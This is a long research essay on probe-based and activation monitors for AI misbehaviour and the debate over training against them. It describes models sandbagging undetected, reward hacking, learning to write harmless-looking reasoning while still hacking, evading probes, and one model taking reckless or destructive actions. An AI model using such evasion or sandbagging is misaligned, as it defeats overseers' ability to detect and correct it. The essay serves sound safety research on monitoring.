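One of the sandbagging models, Cedar, imitated a weaker model so well that the blue team found nothing suspicious in its transcripts. Deception probes gave Cedar raised scores across many tests, but the team didn't trust the probes enough to act on those scores. The team concluded in its report that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar."

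The team had some reason to distrust the probes. The red team had taught two of the models to overuse double negatives, which set off the probes. An innocent model, Maple, looked suspicious because the team had compared its scores with those from a small set of ordinary chats. The difference disappeared with a larger and more varied set. The probes also failed on the other sandbagging model, Oak, but this time the team noticed, because the probe's scores did not rise when it told Oak to do badly on purpose. The team therefore disregarded those scores. Any developer can run this check, but a probe that passes may still miss misbehaviour that nobody asked for.

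Training on one correct demonstration was more informative. It sharply improved Cedar's performance, which exposed the sandbagging, but it also improved some models that weren't sandbagging. The exercise included only two sandbagging models, too few to estimate a detection rate. The rules also barred the red team from training against activation monitors, so the exercise was an easier test than one on a model trained under a probe penalty.

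Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a larger comparison in *AuditBench*, using 56 models that each had one of 14 hidden behaviours. An AI investigator that could only chat with the models identified the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts. The best tool, which generated many varied prompts for the model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that read or altered activations helped with some models but never matched the best text-based tools. None of them was a probe fitted to labelled misbehaviour, so the result is little evidence about how well such probes work. The investigator also sometimes failed to use good evidence from its tools, as the blue team had with Cedar.

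NLAs did better in an audit of a Claude Haiku 3.5 variant with a hidden motive. According to Anthropic, investigators with an NLA found the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts without seeing the model's training data, compared with less than 3% for those with other tools. However, an NLA for a later layer did not reveal the motive.

### Does the probe add anything to reading the text?

A probe can pass every test above and still be redundant. In July 2026, a researcher trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on arithmetic with a faulty grader that also accepted the wrong answer produced by ignoring every minus sign. The model found this loophole only when the prompt included that wrong answer as a hint. It then learned to copy the hint within about five training steps.

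A probe detected the copied answers with an AUROC of 0.998, but a program that compared the answer with the hint was right every time, and the size of the answer alone gave an AUROC of 0.98. The probe also couldn't provide an early warning, since its AUROC was 0.565 at the last token of the prompt. The researcher then made the grader require written working, hoping for a hack that would be harder to see, but the model learned to do the arithmetic instead of copying. The experiment shows that a near-perfect AUROC means little without a text-only comparison. It doesn't show that probes are redundant on harder tasks, because it used one tiny model and a single run of each version.

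The text reader in that comparison should be strong. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to infer facts such as a writer's native language. Qwen did better with NLA descriptions of its own activations than with the text, but Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than either from the text alone. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, found that an AI investigator predicted how editing a prompt would change a model's behaviour just as well from the transcript alone as with the help of NLAs or two other activation readers. However, that test was about the causes of behaviour, which an alarm doesn't need to identify to detect the behaviour.

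Cedar is the best example here of a probe detecting something the text didn't reveal. The useful measure is therefore how many of the text monitor's misses the probe catches. Suppose a text monitor catches 90 of 100 hacks and a probe catches 80. If all 80 are among the 90, the probe adds no detections, though it may still save money as a first filter. If the probe catches 8 of the 10 hacks that the text monitor misses, only 2 get past both.

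### A checklist for one training run

In this hypothetical example, a developer trains a coding model and penalizes it when a probe detects that it is tampering with tests. By the end of training, the probe flags almost nothing. The figures below are invented.

1. **Save the materials before training.** The developer keeps the original model, the probe and its threshold, along with 200 confirmed hacks and 600 honest answers. Half of each set is for fitting new probes and half for testing them. A text monitor stays out of training.
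2. **Rescore the saved hacks.** The probe caught 93 of the 100 test hacks before training and catches 58 now. Its silence is therefore weak evidence that the model has stopped hacking.
3. **Check the behaviour independently.** Hidden tests on 3,000 new answers reveal 12 hacks, all of which return memorised outputs instead of solving the problem. The probe catches 1 of them on the trained model's activations and 2 on the original's, so it would have missed most of them even without drift.
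4. **Refit the probe.** A new linear probe catches 94 of the 100 old test hacks but only 3 of the 12 new ones. The old hacks are still linearly readable, so there is no need for a nonlinear probe or another layer. The problem is a lack of examples of the new hack.
5. **Use the new cases sparingly.** The developer adds 6 of the new hacks and several thousand honest answers to the fitting data. The next probe catches all 6 of the remaining hacks, which puts its true positive rate on this kind of hack above only 61%.
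6. **Compare it with the text monitor.** The text monitor misses 2 of those 6 hacks and the probe catches both, which is a reason to keep the probe, though a weak one with so few cases.
7. **Search for hacks without labels.** The developer trains an NLA on the new model and samples answers that passed every check. Several descriptions return to the theme of satisfying a grader. People read those answers and confirm 9 more hacks, which the developer divides between fitting and testing before repeating steps 5 and 6.
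8. **Reset the alarm.** The developer chooses a new threshold using honest answers from the trained model, then confirms on 300 others that false alarms are rare. The saved transcripts stay in storage for the next update.

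## Should internal monitors be used in training or kept out of it?

The most informative of these checks need a monitor that never influenced training. Some researchers conclude that developers should keep all tools that read a model's internals out of training, so that the evidence from those tools stays trustworthy. Others object that nobody yet knows how much damage training with these tools does, and that a ban could rule out a useful way to make models safer.

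### The argument for a ban

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, gave an early version of the argument in his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*. He argued that "optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability," because training a model against a detector of bad thoughts produces partly better thoughts and partly bad thoughts that are harder to detect.

In *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz turned this into a rule that developers should train only on a model's output, never on the method that produced it or on what an interpretability technique reveals about that method. He thinks that otherwise the model learns to defeat the technique, and the developer can no longer see misbehaviour when it matters most.

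This is mainly an argument about evidence. A penalty might improve the model's behaviour and still leave the developer unable to tell whether it had. Matt MacDermott illustrates the problem with an example that *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026), an essay surveying the debate, retells. Suppose only 10% of a developer's ideas for training produce an aligned model, meaning one that does what its developer intends. A test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. If the developer trains models without using the test and then discards those that fail, the chance that a surviving model is aligned is

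$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.1} = 50\%$$

If the developer instead penalises models during training for failing the test, and the test is easy to fool, every model passes and the chance stays at about 10%.

By the same arithmetic, a spare monitor with the same accuracy would raise the chance from 50% to 90% if its errors were independent of the first monitor's, but would leave it at 50% if it made exactly the same errors.

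MacDermott's 10% depends on the assumption that fooling the test is easier than becoming aligned, and the two sides disagree about that assumption. In experiments, penalties stopped Fel and colleagues' model from opening the forbidden file, but Wong and colleagues' model kept hacking in most of the standard coding runs.

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, goes further than Mowshowitz. He objects even to training against detectors that read only the output, because this also rewards bad behaviour that looks good. His position is consistent, but it would rule out most of the methods developers now use to make models helpful and honest.

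### The argument for finding out

In February 2026, Neel Nanda, who worked with Wong and Engels on the reward-hacking experiments, defended research on training with internals. He pointed out that all alignment training optimizes some stand-in for good behaviour. Developers accept this for outputs, and he sees no reason in principle why activations should be different. Activations might also help developers learn things they can't tell from outputs, such as whether a model behaved well only because it knew someone was watching.

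Nanda's optimism rests on the idea that training usually takes the easiest route to a high reward. If a model can succeed honestly, the monitor only has to be harder to defeat than the honest solution is to learn. The monitor has to withstand a great deal of pressure when defeating it is the only way to succeed. This idea fits Wong and colleagues' later finding that the same kinds of monitor worked better when the model could solve more of the problems.

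He also thinks that developers can hold some monitors back from training. After training against one fixed probe, they could fit another, or use a nonlinear probe or a probe for a different concept. Bronson Schoen replied that the argument depends entirely on the held-back detector. If a developer trains on internals and the bad behaviour is no longer visible, it may now be hidden in the internals, and there may be nothing deeper left to inspect. Schoen also expects AI companies to adopt any useful method unless someone has already shown that it causes harm, which puts the burden of proof on the wrong side.

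Nanda answered that showing such harm should be fairly easy and was a high priority for research. Two of the questions he listed as open in February now have partial answers: whether a new probe would work after a model was trained against a fixed one, and how much harder a probe is to break when no gradient passes through it. In Fel and colleagues' language-model experiments, new probes recovered most or all of the lost accuracy, and blocking the gradient through the old probe prevented most of the damage to it.

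Nanda's biggest technical worry was that refitting the probe throughout training would push the model to become unreadable to probes in general. This has less support so far. Libon and colleagues refitted their probes after every update, and new linear probes still worked afterwards. Frequent refitting did produce a nonlinear code in Fel and colleagues' small residual network, but they deleted the concept outright instead of penalising it. All of these language models are far smaller than frontier models, so Nanda's worry could still prove right.

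One commenter had the opposite worry, that reinforcement learning might teach a model to avoid many probes at once, whereas a gradient through one probe would break only that probe. But Fel and colleagues found that attached training, which sends gradients through the probe, also damaged probes at other layers.

### How hard would it be?

Nanda also argued that research carried little immediate risk, because changing frontier developers' training systems to use model internals would be a "massive pain". He expected developers to do it only for a large gain.

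Commenters disagreed, arguing that a developer could run each finished answer through the model again, apply the probe, and add its score to the reward. One commenter estimated that this would take a few days to implement and add little risk, since a probe needs little memory and compute. Nanda accepted that this version would be easier than he had suggested, but thought the extra pass and added complexity would still put developers off, because training runs are delicate and mistakes in them are expensive.

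Another participant in the discussion pointed out that a traditional reward model is a language model with a linear layer on top, which makes it nearly a probe. The comparison is fair, but a reward model computes its own activations from the finished text, so it is more like a probe on a separate, frozen model that reads the text than a probe on the model being trained.

Nanda's point about difficulty has weakened since then. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that activation classifiers now run on every token the company's more capable models sample during reinforcement learning with tools. A developer that already computes these scores during training has done most of the engineering needed to add them to the reward, so whether to do so is mostly a policy question.

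### Byrnes's exception

Steven Byrnes, who studies how brain-like AI might work, agrees with Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz about language models. His *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026) calls using interpretability in the straightforward way to train these models almost certainly a very bad idea. But he doesn't think the objection applies to every possible design.

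Byrnes gives the example of human compassion. People feel bad when they believe a friend is suffering, even if the friend is far away and out of sight. Byrnes infers that the brain's reward system responds to something inside a learned model of the world, which makes that system a kind of internal monitor. Yet the unpleasantness of recognising suffering doesn't normally cause people to lose the ability to recognise it.

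Byrnes explains this by separating beliefs from desires. In his simplified picture, prediction errors update beliefs, and rewards update desires. The monitor reads the beliefs and affects the reward, but the reward can't directly change them. In a language model, the same weights hold both beliefs and desires, so a reward that depends on the monitor can also change what the monitor reads.

A frozen reader provides part of this separation, but it stops learning. In Byrnes's design, the beliefs would keep improving through prediction, so the monitor would not have to rely on an old version of the model.

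About a week after publishing, Byrnes added a footnote that weakens the argument. Suppose the system can already form two deceptive plans, one that sets off the monitor and one that doesn't. If it happens to try the second, the reward reinforces that plan. This is semantic evasion, and it requires no change in the beliefs. Byrnes still considers the design much less obviously doomed than the usual one, because the reward can't directly create an undetectable plan that doesn't already exist.

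Nobody knows how to build this separation into a language model. One commenter suggested applying the monitor's updates only to the weights responsible for desires, but added that such weights may not exist.

### Goodfire's argument and its interest

Goodfire makes the strongest commercial case for using model internals in training. In a February 2026 essay on what the company calls "intentional design", co-founder Thomas McGrath described the aim as understanding what a model is learning and using that understanding to guide its training. He denied that Goodfire wants to write networks by hand or build human rules into them.

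Goodfire's founders discussed the approach in a 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution, *Don't Fight Backprop*. Backprop (backpropagation) is the algorithm that computes gradients. The title's advice is similar to Nanda's argument about the easiest route. An intervention is more likely to last if the model has another good way to do the task than if training keeps pushing against the intervention.

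One idea is to split a gradient into meaningful components and apply only the desirable ones. In the forum discussion *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability* (2026), someone asked whether this avoids the problem with penalising a detector. Someone replied that it would only if Goodfire could interpret every component correctly, because otherwise the pressure would move to the parts that nobody understands.

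Fel and colleagues' Waterbirds experiment shows that this can happen. When they penalised one fixed direction, the network moved information about the background to another. But requiring complete understanding may be too strict. Their sycophancy penalty worked even though they did not fully understand the model, and the original direction still detected sycophancy fairly well afterwards.

Goodfire announced a round of funding on the day it published McGrath's essay. By July it had opened a private test of Silico, a platform for training language models, and demonstrated it with its method of rewarding models with probe scores. Critics worry that the company will sell such methods to frontier developers, whose use of them would make tools needed for audits less reliable. Goodfire has a commercial interest in the outcome of this debate, but its researchers have also published evidence against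 some uses of probes, including the attached runs that badly damaged the original monitor.

### What happened with written reasoning

Much of the opposition to using monitors in training comes from experiments on chains of thought. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) used one language model to check another's reasoning for signs of reward hacking, and lowered the reward when it found them. At first, the trained model became more capable and hacked no more than it did without the penalty. With further training, it learned to write harmless-looking reasoning while it continued to hack. The researchers, most of them at OpenAI, advised developers not to put strong training pressure on chains of thought.

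Their monitor saw only the model's reasoning, not its code edits or other actions, because they wanted to isolate the pressure on the reasoning. Josh Levy objected that this made concealment the easiest solution, since the model could satisfy the monitor by changing what it wrote about the hack. If the monitor had also seen the hack, honest work might have been easier than concealment. Anthropic found that a model trained against both an output monitor and a reasoning monitor could not use its reasoning to get past the pair, which gives some support for using varied monitors.

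*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (Drori and colleagues, 2026) found that training against a monitor that sees only outputs can still make a model's reasoning less informative, in two ways. First, a model that learns to write safe-looking outputs may generalise and write safe-looking reasoning too. Second, the reasoning comes before the output, so if harmless-looking reasoning is more often followed by an output the monitor accepts, training reinforces that reasoning along with the output, even though the monitor never read it.

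### Are activations different?

Something similar can happen to activations when nobody uses a probe in training. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* (2026), an essay by a researcher at the AI safety group Aether, describes experiments by Taufeeque and colleagues in which models learned to write the expected test results directly into their code. General deception probes became much less accurate, and adding a probe penalty did not increase the drift in activations. A new probe fitted to the task still detected this hardcoding perfectly.

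Reinforcement learning directly changes the probability of each word in a model's written reasoning because the model samples those words. Activations aren't sampled, so a probe penalty doesn't put the same direct pressure on them as long as no gradient flows back through the probe's score.

The Aether essay adds that developers can fit new probes to other layers or other data, but if training moves a computation out of the written reasoning altogether, no monitor that reads only the reasoning can recover it. People can read written reasoning directly but need tools to read activations, so a probe penalty takes less away from human auditors. A probe penalty can also change what the model writes, however, which weakens this last point. The author replies that the evasive text in past experiments was easy to recognise, for example because the model presented its shortcut as good engineering.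 A more capable model might write evasive text that is harder to recognise.

The essay would let developers train on some measures of good behaviour if they hold out others whose errors are not correlated with those of the measures used in training. Nobody has yet measured these correlations well. Developers also have a limited number of monitors, and each one they use in training becomes less useful as a check.

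A strong penalty can sometimes make a model honest. In all four models that Taufeeque and colleagues studied, combining large probe penalties with large KL penalties produced honest models that passed the tests as often as models with no incentive to cheat. Wong and colleagues had less success, as some of their runs with large penalties collapsed. A developer can't yet assume that a working setting exists for a new task.

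The behavior that the rest of the reward encourages may matter as much as the kind of monitor. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* also discusses work by Kaufmann and colleagues, who classified rewards on written reasoning by how they relate to rewards on the output. When the two conflicted, training made the reasoning harder to monitor. A probe penalty on test tampering creates a similar conflict if tampering still earns reward from the tests. A developer can remove that conflict by fixing the tests.

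### Using a monitor without adding it to the reward

The simplest compromise is to use the monitor to find faulty tasks and repair them. If a probe flags answers that redefine the test function, the developer changes the task so that redefining the function no longer works. Unlike a penalty for flagged answers, the repair also stops hacks of the same kind that the probe would have missed.

But repairing tasks still selects for hacks the monitor can't detect. Suppose a training set has 100 faulty tasks, and a probe can detect the hacks on 80 of them. If the developer repairs those 80, the model can hack only the other 20, which is a large improvement. The probe now detects none of the remaining hacks, although neither the probe nor the model's representations have changed. Baker and colleagues warned about this possibility but had found no evidence of it in practice. Mowshowitz takes it more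 seriously, and would count any use of a monitor that affects training as pressure on the monitor.

A proposal from July 2025 called "add, don't replace" tries to improve a model's answers without reducing the monitor's ability to detect bad ones. The developer leaves the model's first attempt alone and trains a correction that follows an alarm:

1. The model answers as usual, and the monitor checks the answer.
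2. If the monitor flags it, a message asks the model to try again without misbehaving.
3. Training rewards the second attempt if the monitor accepts it, but blocks any update based on the first.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 600 of 10,000 answers, and the monitor flags 500 of them with no false alarms. The model then retries those 500. If 450 of the second attempts are honest and 50 misbehave undetected, users receive 150 bad answers instead of 600. The monitor still flags 500 first attempts, so the developer can see how often the model misbehaves before correction.

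Training on second attempts might still affect first attempts, because both use the same weights. The developer would notice if the number of flags fell, and could put the correction in a small set of added weights that are active only during the second attempt. In another version, the developer trains these added weights against the monitor and switches them on only after an alarm. Both versions need a different monitor for second attempts, because training has put those attempts under pressure to satisfy the original monitor. The proposal included no experiments.

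*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* suggests using a language model to describe detected misbehaviour at several levels of generality and derive a principle from it. The developer would then train the monitored model to reason about that principle, in the hope that it learns to avoid the whole class of behaviour, including cases the monitor would miss. Developers could also use probes only to filter or label data, though filtering and labelling have both failed when the probe missed enough bad cases.

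Whether to use a monitor in training may depend on what it finds. The same essay favors training against careless work and reward hacking more than training against scheming, in which a model deliberately deceives its developers. If a monitor catches a model scheming, the essay usually advises against deploying the model. Nanda similarly expects less harm from using internals to improve a model's coding style than from using them to reduce deception, because developers don't need a coding-style probe to tell whether the model is safe.

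### What developers report doing

OpenAI's published account describes activation classifiers as alarms. If later stages of monitoring find a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the system alerts staff. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company estimates that the whole monitoring system adds about 20% to the compute used for the inference it monitors. OpenAI also describes improving its reward models to discourage unsafe behaviour, but doesn't say whether classifier scores contribute to any reward.

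OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra calls preserving the monitorability of written reasoning "a core goal of the research program", but acknowledges that monitorability has declined. The model's system card, as quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor* (2026), lists activation monitoring among the alternatives OpenAI is investigating, and also mentions work on training that encourages monitorability without rewarding concealment. OpenAI therefore has not ruled out training for monitorability, though it warns against penalising bad thoughts.

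Anthropic has used model internals to examine training and audit finished models. Its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview has a section on large-scale monitoring of activations in transcripts from reinforcement learning. Two months later, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses indicated it was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive. Such an audit would be much less convincing if Anthropic had trained the model to keep the same signals low.

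In its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends a shared norm that developers should, all else equal, prefer not to train chains of thought to "look nice". The brief describes monitoring of reasoning as one of several layers of protection.

A developer can try to keep a monitor out of training and fail. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (2026) discusses an error that Anthropic disclosed in its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview. The reward function could see the model's written reasoning in about 8% of training episodes. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and a separate, much smaller one had also affected Opus 4.6. Redwood notes that Anthropic did not rely much on written reasoning in its safety case, and doubts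 that these accidents are the main reason Anthropic's models reveal less in their reasoning than OpenAI's.

Redwood suggests inspecting 100 random inputs to the reward function. This would almost certainly find an error that affects 8% of episodes, but would have at most about a 1% chance of finding the smaller error, which affected fewer than one in 10,000. A better test for rare errors is to change only the reasoning in many transcripts and check whether the reward changes. A developer could also alter a probe's score to check whether it affects the reward, although this would not reveal whether staff had used the probe to decide which tasks to repair.
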